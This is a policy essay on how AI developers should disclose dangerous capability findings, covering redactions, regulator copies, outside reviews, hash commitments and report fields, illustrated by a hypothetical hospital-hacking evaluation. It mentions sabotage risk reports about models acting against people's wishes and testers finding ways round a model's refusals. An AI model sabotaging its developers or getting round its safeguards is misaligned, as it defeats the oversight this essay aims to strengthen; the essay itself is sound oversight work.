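The best argument for commercial redactions is that they can also protect the public, because details of how a model was trained could help a rival build an equally dangerous one with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing power and training as examples of information the company cannot publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. Developers would probably show outsiders less and write less down if a law forced them to publish everything they showed to outsiders.

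The argument against them is that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be evidence of a model's risk. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research could leave safety work behind, but the methods that make it faster are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

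That reason is plausible but could cover almost anything useful about a capable model. The company also decides for itself whether the reason applies, at a time when a worrying report might put off investors.

A rule can settle most of these disputes by allowing commercial redactions for how the developer built the model, such as its training data, methods and computing power. It should not allow them for what the model can do, how testers measured it, or how well the safeguards work. In the hospital report, this would let the developer redact perhaps one paragraph on why the new model was better at hacking than the last. When the danger comes from how the developer builds its models, the public version can give a range, and the reviewer can say whether the full evidence supports it.

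None of this applies to the version that goes to the government. Officials can keep trade secrets confidential, and the EU's AI Office already receives almost unredacted reports.

### Giving the regulator an unredacted copy

The simplest check is to let a regulator compare the public version with the full text. The state laws require developers to keep the text of redacted passages for five years, but officials see it only if they ask. A rule should make the developer send the regulator the full text automatically, with the ground for each redaction written beside it.

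A small office doesn't have to examine every cut. Suppose a report has 30 redactions, three of which are improper. An official who checks ten at random will find at least one of the three with a probability of

1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) = 72%

If the official penalizes an improper redaction by checking all 30, the developer has good reason to be careful with each one.

The full copy is a target for thieves. If an office has poor security, its staff could read the report in a secure room at the developer's premises, an arrangement Charnock and colleagues suggested in earlier work on outside testing. But the developer would then hold the only copy and could alter it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies are reluctant to share internal documents because a court may be able to demand them once they have been shared. The rule should exempt restricted versions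 from public records requests and set out how the regulator must respond if a court asks for one.

This check fails if the officials lack the expertise to judge a redaction, or if they are too close to the company to object. It also fails if the developer left the worst evidence out of both versions, since officials comparing the two would then find nothing wrong.

### What an outside reviewer can vouch for

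An outside reviewer can read the full text and tell the public whether the redactions mislead. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers asked what the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redaction mattered to their disagreements with the report. Both Anthropic reports concerned the risk that the company's models would act against people's wishes in ways that led to catastrophe.

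| METR publication | What Anthropic withheld | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Small passages on training, differences between models and internal research | Reasonable, but some of the removed details were material to METR's assessment |
| March 2026 | Five passages, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one at little cost |
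| November 2026, review of a risk report | Parts of the private version of the August report | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |
| November 2026, METR's own assessment | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR published its conclusions, with a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss |

The first review improved the public report. METR had relied on redacted details to judge how far Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. In the final version, Anthropic said it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power it had effectively used. Readers still did not get the number, but they learned that METR's agreement partly depended on it.

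A reviewer can also catch a public sentence that is accurate but too confident. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the estimate was so close to two. A rule should therefore forbid developers from removing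 the uncertainty from a conclusion when they shorten it.

A reviewer who checks only the redactions will miss information that was never in the report. During the March 2026 review, Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that one set of experiments had methodological problems. Neither fact was in the risk report, so neither counted as a redaction. METR mentioned both, but said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to include or omit each thing it had shared privately. A rule should require reviewers to say whether they learned anything missing from the public version that would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

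Readers also have to trust the reviewer's interpretation. In the October assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read it differently, but they could not see it. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

The reviewer's independence matters too, since a company can choose its reviewer and decide whether to invite them back. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on what they find. For a mandatory report, the regulator should choose the reviewer, and for the most serious findings it should appoint two reviewers who write their statements separately.

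### Proving later what the developer knew

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, even a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used hashes for unpatched flaws, and the same method works for a whole report.

1. On March 31, 2027, the developer finishes the restricted version of the hospital report, which gives the top score as 9.
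2. It adds a long random number to the end of the file.
3. It runs the file through SHA-256, a widely used public hash function, and gets a string of 64 characters.
4. It sends the string to the coordinator, which publishes it with the date. The file itself stays secret.
5. In 2028, a court asks what the developer knew in March 2027. The developer hands over the file, including the random number.
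6. An expert runs the file through SHA-256. If the result matches the published string, this exact text existed by March 31, 2027.

Changing a single character produces a very different SHA-256 string. The string for "9" begins with 19581e27, and the string for "7" begins with 7902699b. If a developer later changed the score from 9 to 7, the string for the whole file would change, so the developer could not pass off the altered file as the original.

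The random number in step 2 stops people from guessing the score. If the developer had hashed only the score, anyone could hash all 21 possible scores, from 0 to 20, and see which one matched. A random number of 128 binary digits multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to try.

The developer should also hash each redacted passage separately, with its own random number. The developer can then release one passage later without revealing the others, and readers can confirm that the text is the original.

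A hash proves that a text existed by a certain date, but the text may still be false or incomplete. A developer could also write an alarming report and a reassuring one, publish a hash of each, and later reveal whichever suited it. The coordinator should therefore accept only one hash for each numbered version of a report. If the developer claims to have lost the file, the hash is useless unless the regulator has a copy.

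Publishing a hash also reveals that something is being withheld. This could matter when the existence of a surprising capability is still confidential. The coordinator could avoid the problem by combining all the hashes it receives each week into a single published string, and adding dummy hashes so that it publishes a string even in weeks when it receives none.

### Setting an expiry date for each redaction

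Most reasons for a redaction weaken over time, as hospitals install defences, developers repair safeguards, and rivals discover the same training methods. Without an expiry date, nobody has to check whether the reason still applies. The developer should therefore give each redaction an expiry date and state it in the public version.

| Redacted item in the hospital report | Ground | What happens, and when |
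|---|---|---|
| The safeguard weakness | Security | The developer publishes it on August 28, 2027, 90 days after the report |
| Results for each practice network | Public safety | An official reviews it after 6 months |
| Prompts and transcripts | Public safety | An official reviews them after 12 months |
| The training method that improved the model | Trade secret | The developer publishes it after 12 months, unless an official agrees to an extension |

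These periods are estimates. The 12-month period for the training method is longer than the 2026 estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A company that wants to keep a method secret for longer should have to show that rivals still don't have it and that publishing it would not help someone build a dangerous model.

Security and commercial redactions can end automatically, but public-safety redactions should not, because a passage that would help someone make a biological weapon may be just as dangerous in ten years. An official should review each public-safety redaction when it reaches its expiry date, and can renew it for another fixed period but must record why. The controlled-access system for the protein-design study similarly allows its managers to release material once it is no longer hazardous.

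Officials may come to renew redactions automatically, because one who releases a passage too early could be blamed for an attack, while one who keeps renewing a redaction will rarely hear a complaint. Publishing the number of renewals and having a different official handle every second one would help a little. Developers should also have to keep the full text for as long as the redaction lasts. Under the state laws, a developer could delete the full text of a May 2027 report in 2032, so a six-year redaction might end with nothing left to publish.

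### Redactions that reveal what they hide

In its first review, METR praised Anthropic for marking each redaction where it occurred, because this assured readers that the rest of the text was intact. But the position of a redaction can reveal what was removed. Suppose the hospital report has an alphabetical table of the systems that volunteers broke into, and the developer blacks out the entry between "imaging" and "laboratory". Many readers would guess "infusion pumps". If the table gives a total of nine and the visible rows add up to seven, readers also know that the hidden number is two.

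The reason given for a redaction can also reveal information. If a chapter about one disease has a short gap labelled "public safety", a misuser can infer that the testers found something worth hiding. In the March 2026 review, METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would have been a better label for one passage than "public safety reasons". A more exact label helps honest readers judge the redaction, but it may help a misuser do the same.

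Some of this is easy to prevent. The developer can use a marker of the same length for every gap, put lists in random order, and remove totals that expose a hidden number. It should also delete redacted text from the file instead of covering it with a black box, since readers can sometimes copy the text underneath. For the most dangerous passages, it can move them to an annex of the restricted version and tell the public only how many it moved and why. Readers then lose the assurance that METR valued, so the outside reviewer should confirm that the annex contains only such passages.

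Before publication, someone who has not seen the full text should spend a day trying to fill in the gaps with search engines and a capable AI model. The developer should rewrite any passage that this person reconstructs.

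## What the report must contain to be useful

An overseer who receives a dangerous capability finding can restrict the model, warn the people at risk, ask for more tests or do nothing. A score alone is a poor basis for choosing, so the overseer also needs results with and without safeguards, a comparison with what people can do without the model, an account of how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, and the developer's estimate of how likely its conclusions are to be wrong. The EU Code of Practice already requires most of this in confidential reports, but published reports have often left some of it out.

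### From decisions to fields

| Decision | What the overseer must judge | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model | Whether misusers could do serious harm with it despite the safeguards | Results with and without safeguards, attempts to defeat the safeguards, who has access |
| Warn people at risk | Who is exposed and what they can do about it | Kind of target, skill an attacker needs, when similar models may appear, defensive steps |
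| Ask for more tests | Whether better evidence could change the decision | Sample sizes, uncertainty ranges, limits on time and computing power, tests the developer has not run |
| Do nothing | Whether the model really lacks the ability | The score that would rule the ability out, human baselines, sample transcripts, the testers' effort |

Recipients need the most detail to justify doing nothing. A warning needs the least detail about the test itself. For example, hospital managers can disconnect old equipment without knowing how many attempts the testers made.

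Developers will not be able to fill in every field when they first report. Early securities notices on cyberattacks were vague partly because companies filed them before they knew much. The form should accept "not yet known" in any field, as long as the developer adds a date by which it expects to know.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report a model's results from both before and after they add safeguards (pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results), because the appropriate action depends on both.

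| | The safeguarded model usually refuses | The safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without safeguards find a dangerous ability | Offer the model only as a controlled service, and protect the weights | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |
| Tests without safeguards find none | Probably safe, even with public weights | Probably safe for now, but fix the safeguards before the next model |

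The report must state both what dangerous abilities the model has and whether it refuses dangerous requests. Without the abilities, an overseer cannot tell how much harm would follow if thieves stole the weights, and without the refusals, whether customers could use those abilities.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost always answered. The scores gave a lower bound on what each model knew. To measure refusals, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

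| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

They then tried two illustrative danger thresholds. If 60% correct is too high, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, o1 may be safe to offer as a controlled service, and the other two may be safe even if their weights are public. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models may be safe to release, though GPT-4o's willingness to comply is still a bad sign for its successors. The verdicts on o1 and GPT-4o depend on the threshold, so a report must state the threshold and the reason for it.

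A chemistry quiz is only a rough proxy for the ability to make a weapon, and 39 requests is a small sample. A model that complied with five of them could have a true compliance rate of about 6% to 27%, so the test cannot rank the three more cautious models. All four models are also far behind today's, so the experiment doesn't show how dangerous current models are. It is still good evidence that each result can mislead without the other.

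Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports and found that few gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Google reported only safeguarded results for Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove the safeguards by training the model further on data of their choice. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. Meta described some models in its cyber tests as having no guardrails, but they still refused some requests. Every score should therefore come with the share of requests that the model refused, not just a label such as "low-refusal".

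The report should cover both what the model can do and how reliably it refuses, even though a developer could argue that a release is safe by showing either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses to use it. Bowen and colleagues argue that the other result still helps people plan for stolen weights or a more capable successor. This is persuasive for a disclosure rule, because overseers have to decide more than whether a release is safe. Finding out which abilities the safeguards block requires a version of the model without refusals. That version is itself worth stealing, which is a reason to guard it closely and delete it when testing ends.

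Removing safeguards doesn't always raise a model's score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed refusals also damaged the model's abilities. An overseer should treat the higher of the two scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

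### The conditions behind a score

The format of a test can hide a difference in ability between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had asked the models to pick the single correct answer to each question. When the test's makers used their recommended format, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the models' virology skills had stopped improving.

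A missing human baseline can be just as misleading. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model had beaten them on three tests and was plausibly level on the rest. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

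A report also needs to state the exact version of the model and the limits on its resources, as results from 2026 show. After the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a later stage. UK AISI reports that this version was the first to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An overseer relying on the earlier results would have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which had the same model name.

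The institute also caps the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model can use in some tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, removing the cap would push success rates so high that the institute could no longer estimate the models' ability reliably. A report that gives a score without stating the cap leaves out one of the main reasons for the score.

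A report should say which of its tests are saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. A near-perfect score on such a test doesn't show how much further the model's ability goes. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026 as warning that tests meant to last years "are saturated in months".

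### What the EU Code, STREAM and Illinois require

The EU's Model Report is the most demanding of the legal requirements. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to state the conditions under which that justification would fail. They must include every test result relevant to understanding the risks and describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation. They must also describe the limits of their safeguards and attach any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. Smaller companies can give less detail.

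The Code also sets standards for the tests behind the report. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant misusers could. They must also have adequate access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Two outside testers had far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

STREAM is a voluntary standard for public reports. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, test construction, elicitation, model performance, baselines and interpretation of results. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting the complete standard. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as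 a government testing institute, and print that body's statement instead.

Illinois requires much less. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, its law calls for the same summaries of risk assessments as California's and New York's, but unlike them requires a machine-readable format.

| Field | EU Model Report | STREAM | Illinois summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All results relevant to understanding the risk | The most relevant statistics, such as the average and the best run | A summary of results |
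| Uncertainty | Assumptions about how people will use the model | An uncertainty range and the number of runs for each test | Not listed |
| Elicitation | How testers drew out the model's ability | Methods, with prompts and resource limits for full credit | Not listed |
| Human baselines | Where applicable | Who took part, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there are none | Not listed |
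| Safeguards | Risk with safeguards compared with risk when the model is fully elicited | Which safeguards were active in each test, and any attempts to defeat them | Other steps taken under the developer's safety framework |
| Examples | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | At least one question and answer, redacted if necessary | Not listed |
| What would change the conclusion | Conditions under which the justification fails | Results that would have falsified it | Not listed |
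| Outlook | Plans for the model over the next six months | Likely performance in three to six months, or longer for public weights | Not listed |

The EU's five random samples let officials check whether a test worked. A developer that chose its own examples could pick ones where the model looked harmless. But if a broken tool had spoiled 10% of the model's attempts, five random samples would include a spoiled attempt only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), compared with 88% for twenty samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a low score is the main argument for safety.

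STREAM improves on the Code most in how it handles uncertainty. The Code does not expressly list a sample size or a range for each score among the test results to be reported, and an official needs both to tell a real difference from luck. STREAM also gives full credit only to developers that say whether they told anyone in advance which results would change their conclusion. This makes it harder for developers to move a threshold after seeing the scores.

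McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test. The current version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and would need changes to cover cyber findings or experiments with volunteers.

The Illinois General Assembly wrote that the machine-readable format is meant "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the act doesn't list the fields a file must contain. Two developers could therefore publish machine-readable files whose results can't be compared. The act encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices. They could do so by agreeing on a file with one row for each test and fixed columns for the model version, safeguards, refusal rate, score, sample size, range, baseline and threshold.

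### How good current reports are

Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. For each test, they counted how many of the applicable criteria the developer had met at least partly. They chose reports among the most detailed of the time, so the average report probably met fewer.

| Report | Best result on any test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
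| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one developer across the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. Developers could therefore make much of the improvement by copying competitors. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said which specific results would have proved its conclusion wrong. Two analysts scored most tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object, but deciding whether a description was detailed enough still took judgement. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

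The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers more companies but a narrower question. It compares what eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, reported about elicitation with the EU Code's standard. The criteria include whether testers adjusted the model's computing time, tools and prompts, and whether they trained it further for the test. Because the institute relied on these reports, a gap may mean that a company did the work but didn't mention it.

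Developers' promises are weaker still. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, the part an overseer most needs when comparing a result with a threshold.

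These percentages measure companies' written commitments, not their reports on models, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The researchers mainly checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one, and used judgement in scoring. The scores are also low partly because the standard came from much older industries.

The leading companies' reporting has since improved in some ways. Anthropic's 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 included results from a version without the usual safeguards. Early that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. But readers of Anthropic's later report on Mythos 5.2 still could not tell what biology score would have changed the company's conclusion, as Mowshowitz complained. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in all three reports from 2025.

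*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes several fields that would expose selective reporting. Developers would state whether they had tested earlier versions without reporting the results, when each audience received the results they did report, and how they weighed openness against the risk of misuse. The question about unreported tests matters most, because a developer could run ten tests and describe the three most reassuring ones perfectly while omitting the other seven.

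A report on one model also goes out of date. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misaligned models, regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than a single report at each release, because companies use their best models internally first. For misuse, overseers still need a report on each finding, but it should state whether the company already uses a more capable model.

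### The hospital report in three stages

The three documents below apply these fields to the hypothetical hospital evaluation, and all their details are invented. On Friday, February 26, 2027, volunteers using a version of the model that does not refuse requests enter their seventh of 20 practice networks. Seven is above the developer's alert mark of six but below its danger threshold of ten. On Monday, March 1, the developer sends the government coordinator a one-page provisional notice.

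| Field | Provisional notice, March 1 |
|---|---|
| Status | Unconfirmed. We do not concede that the model is dangerous. |
| Model | Unreleased, version of February 19. Release no earlier than June 14. |
| Concern | People with little training could use it to break into hospital networks. |
| Results | Volunteers entered 2 of 20 networks with public tools, 3 with the safeguarded model and 7 with a version that does not refuse. |
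| Uncertainty | The true rate behind the 7 could be 18% to 57%. If the model made no difference, we would still see a gap this large about 13% of the time. |
| Confidence | We think there is a 60% chance that further tests will confirm material help. |
| Access | 40 employees and no customers. We stopped adding users on February 27. |
| Not yet known | Whether better tools raise the score, and whether the safeguards survive a determined attack. We expect answers by March 31. |

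By March 31, the developer finishes more tests and sends the full restricted report to the coordinator and the government testing institute, with the prompts, settings and transcripts in annexes.

| Field | Restricted report, March 31 |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker with one computing course, public tools and two days for each network. |
| Results, with 95% ranges | Public tools: 2 of 20 (3–30%). Safeguarded model: 3 (5–36%). No refusals: 7 (18–57%). No refusals, better tools and repeated attempts: 9 (26–66%). |
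| Uplift | 35 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, with a range of 7 to 57. |
| Expert baseline | Three professional security testers, working together without the model, entered 15 of 20. |
| Elicitation | Testers spent 300 hours improving their requests. The score was still rising when they stopped. Annex A gives all tools, settings and token limits. |
| Refusals | The safeguarded model refused 82% of requests, and the other version under 1%. |
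| Safeguards | In 200 hours of attacks, testers found one way round the refusals. We expect to fix it by April 20. Annex B describes it. |
| Transcripts | Annex C has 20 random samples from each round and all nine successes from the last. Two outside experts thought the model did most of the work in seven of the nine. |
| Unreported tests | One pilot round, in which a faulty login spoiled half the attempts. Annex D has the results. |
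| Confidence | 80% that the model gives novices material help. One of our five reviewers put it at 50%, because the practice networks had no security staff watching them. |
| What would change our view | Fewer than 8 successes on 40 new networks, with the settings fixed in advance. |
| Outlook | We expect better tools to take the score past 10 within six months. |
| Decision | We are treating the model as if it had passed the threshold, and will not release it until we fix the safeguards. |

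The confidence figure and the ranges measure different things. The range of 26% to 66% accounts only for chance in a sample of 20. It doesn't account for the possibility that practice networks are easier to enter than real ones, which is why one reviewer was less confident than the others. The report should give both the range and the 80% confidence figure, along with the reviewers' disagreement, so that readers can see how small the test was and why the reviewers differed.

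The public version comes out on May 30.

> Our newest model may help people with little training break into hospital networks. Volunteers who had taken one computing course entered 2 of 20 practice networks with public tools and 3 with the safeguarded model. They entered 7 with a version that does not refuse requests, and 9 when they also had better tools and repeated attempts. Three professionals without the model entered 15. Our danger threshold was 10. With so few networks, the true success rate behind the 9 could be from 26% to 66%, and the score was still rising after 300 hours of work on our requests. We are 80% confident that the model gives novices material help, although one of our five reviewers put the chance at 50%. We are treating the model as if it had passed the threshold. We have removed the requests, settings and transcripts because they could help attackers. The government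 has the full report, and an outside reviewer who read it found that nothing we removed would change our conclusion. Testers found one way round the refusals, which we fixed on April 20 and will describe on August 28. Hospitals should install security updates promptly, disconnect equipment that does not need to be online, and check that they can restore their records from backups.

Each reader can draw different conclusions from these documents.

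| Reader | Can conclude | Cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, from the notice | The model needs closer testing, and no customers have it yet | That the model helps at all, since luck could explain the gap |
| Testing institute, from the restricted report | The model probably helps novices, and here is how to repeat the test | That real hospitals are as easy to enter, or that 9 is the most the model can do |
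| Outside researchers, from the public version | The safeguards hold back most of the measured ability, and the developer's caution fits its scores | How much of the work the model did, or whether the testers used the best methods |
| Hospital managers, from the public version | Less skilled attackers may become more capable, and some defences are worth checking now | Which of their own systems are exposed |
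| Would-be misusers, from the public version | A model with this ability exists | How the testers raised the score or got round the refusals |

On March 1, the coordinator should ask for more tests and check that few people have access. A public warning would be premature. The restricted report gives officials good reason to hold the release until the developer has fixed the safeguards, and to start preparing the makers of hospital software.

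It also gives them a reason to ask for one more test. The developer tried several settings and compared the best result with the baseline, and this kind of comparison tends to exaggerate uplift. A round on 40 new networks, with the settings fixed beforehand, would avoid this. If volunteers entered 18 of them, the success rate would still be 45%, but the range would narrow to between 31% and 60%. If they entered fewer than eight, the developer would withdraw the finding, under the standard it set in March.

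## Enforcing the duty without discouraging testing

The developer in the hospital evaluation tested rigorously, reported an unwelcome result and planned a better test. A disclosure rule can encourage real companies to do the opposite. If developers have to report only the dangers they know about, they can avoid the duty by testing less, making less effort to draw out a model's capabilities or delaying a conclusion. Large fines for hiding results do not solve this problem and can make it worse, because a company that never ran a test has no results to hide. The rule also has to require testing, and developers should face much milder consequences for reporting a dangerous result than for hiding one.

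### How a reporting duty can reduce testing

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2012 that companies have more reason to investigate their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad findings to themselves. A mandatory rule makes companies share more of what they know, but it may also lead them to investigate less.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous capability. Knowing the result is worth $5 million to the developer, which can then avoid some nasty surprises. Reporting a dangerous result costs it $40 million in delayed sales and extra safeguards. If it hides the result, it has a 20% chance of being caught. In millions of dollars, its expected costs are

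test and report = 2 − 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 9

test and hide = 2 − 5 + 0.3 × 0.2 × fine

| Rule | Do not test | Test and hide | Test and report | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine for hiding | 0 | −2.9 (a gain) | 9 | Test and hide |
| $300 million fine for hiding | 0 | 15 | 9 | Do not test |
| The same, plus a $50 million fine for skipping the test, with a 90% chance of being caught | 45 | 15 | 9 | Test and report |
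| $300 million fine for hiding, and reporting costs only $8 million | 0 | 15 | −0.6 (a gain) | Test and report |

Raising the fine from $1 million to $300 million stops the developer from hiding results, but also from testing. Lawmakers can fix this by requiring the test or by reducing the harm that reporting does to the developer. A confidential first notice that does not automatically halt a release would reduce that harm.

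Weak elicitation is harder to punish than a skipped test because the developer can truthfully say that it tested. In the hospital evaluation, the alert mark was six networks out of 20. Suppose that volunteers' true success rate is 15% with the safeguarded model and 45% with a version that does not refuse and has better tools. A test using the second version would reach the alert mark about 94% of the time. A test using only the safeguarded model would reach it about 7% of the time, so the developer would usually have nothing to report.

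### Required tests, logs and audits

The EU Code of Practice already sets standards for how thoroughly signatories must test. The state laws make large developers follow their own safety frameworks, so each company largely decides how much testing it must do. A disclosure rule should set a minimum for everyone. It could require tests for cyber and biological misuse before a model goes into wide internal use, before release, and every six months after release. Each round should include a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Officials should not fix the exact questions, because they soon become too easy for new models and a developer could train its model to do badly on them.

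A dated test log would make the requirement easier to check. Before each test, the developer would record the date, model version, settings and alert threshold, and afterwards add the result or the reason for abandoning the test. If the log lists 12 tests and the report describes nine, an overseer would know to ask about the other three. An overseer could also use the dates to prove that a report was late, which the SEC has rarely tried to do with reports of cyberattacks. The log would miss informal experiments by staff, unless the rule required staff to add anything that raised a concern.

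US law imposes a similar duty in medicine. Sponsors of many clinical trials must register them and report the results within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had met this deadline for only 41% of 4,209 trials, and the government had not fined any of them. Because the trials were registered, outsiders could at least count the missing results.

Audits can catch a false log. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits by a firm with no financial interest in them, and they may not make payment depend on the outcome, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditors will check whether a developer followed its own framework, so one that promised few tests could pass easily.

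An auditor or a government institute should repeat some of the tests that found nothing. If a developer made only a weak effort to draw out the model's capabilities in three of its ten tests, and the institute repeats two at random, it has a 53% chance of picking at least one of the weak ones. It could improve those odds by choosing the tests on which the developer spent the fewest hours.

### What aviation shows about immunity

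The best-known scheme for rewarding prompt reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner had hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

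Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing anything with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.
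- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

The scheme has recently produced roughly 100,000 reports a year, and immunity seems to be part of the reason. Reports of near mid-air collisions rose when the FAA offered immunity for them in 1968 and fell after it withdrew the offer at the end of 1971. The scheme's effect on safety is much less certain. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and warning systems also contributed, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reports. NASA itself warns that a count of voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

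The comparison between pilots and AI developers fails in three ways. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a coordinator would recognise a frontier developer from a description of its model. A pilot who strays off course also knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so filing a report is an easy way to protect against a penalty. A developer has less reason to seek that protection because few outsiders can see the result of a private test. Finally, a developer may earn a great deal by releasing a model a month earlier, while a pilot rarely makes money from a mistake.

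The FAA's separate disclosure programme for airlines is a closer match, though it has gone wrong. An airline that reports its own violation can normally avoid a fine if it stops the violation at once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks, but it kept flying them for several more days, and an FAA supervisor let it. After FAA inspectors complained to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

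AI developers should therefore get immunity on narrower terms than pilots do. A developer that sends its notice within 72 hours of the first credible evidence could avoid a fine for any unintentional breach revealed in the notice, such as running a required test late. It should lose that protection if it altered a result, gave more people access to the model while officials were still assessing the notice, or reported only because an outsider was about to. People harmed by the model should still be able to sue. Employees who report their own mistakes could get terms closer to the pilots'.

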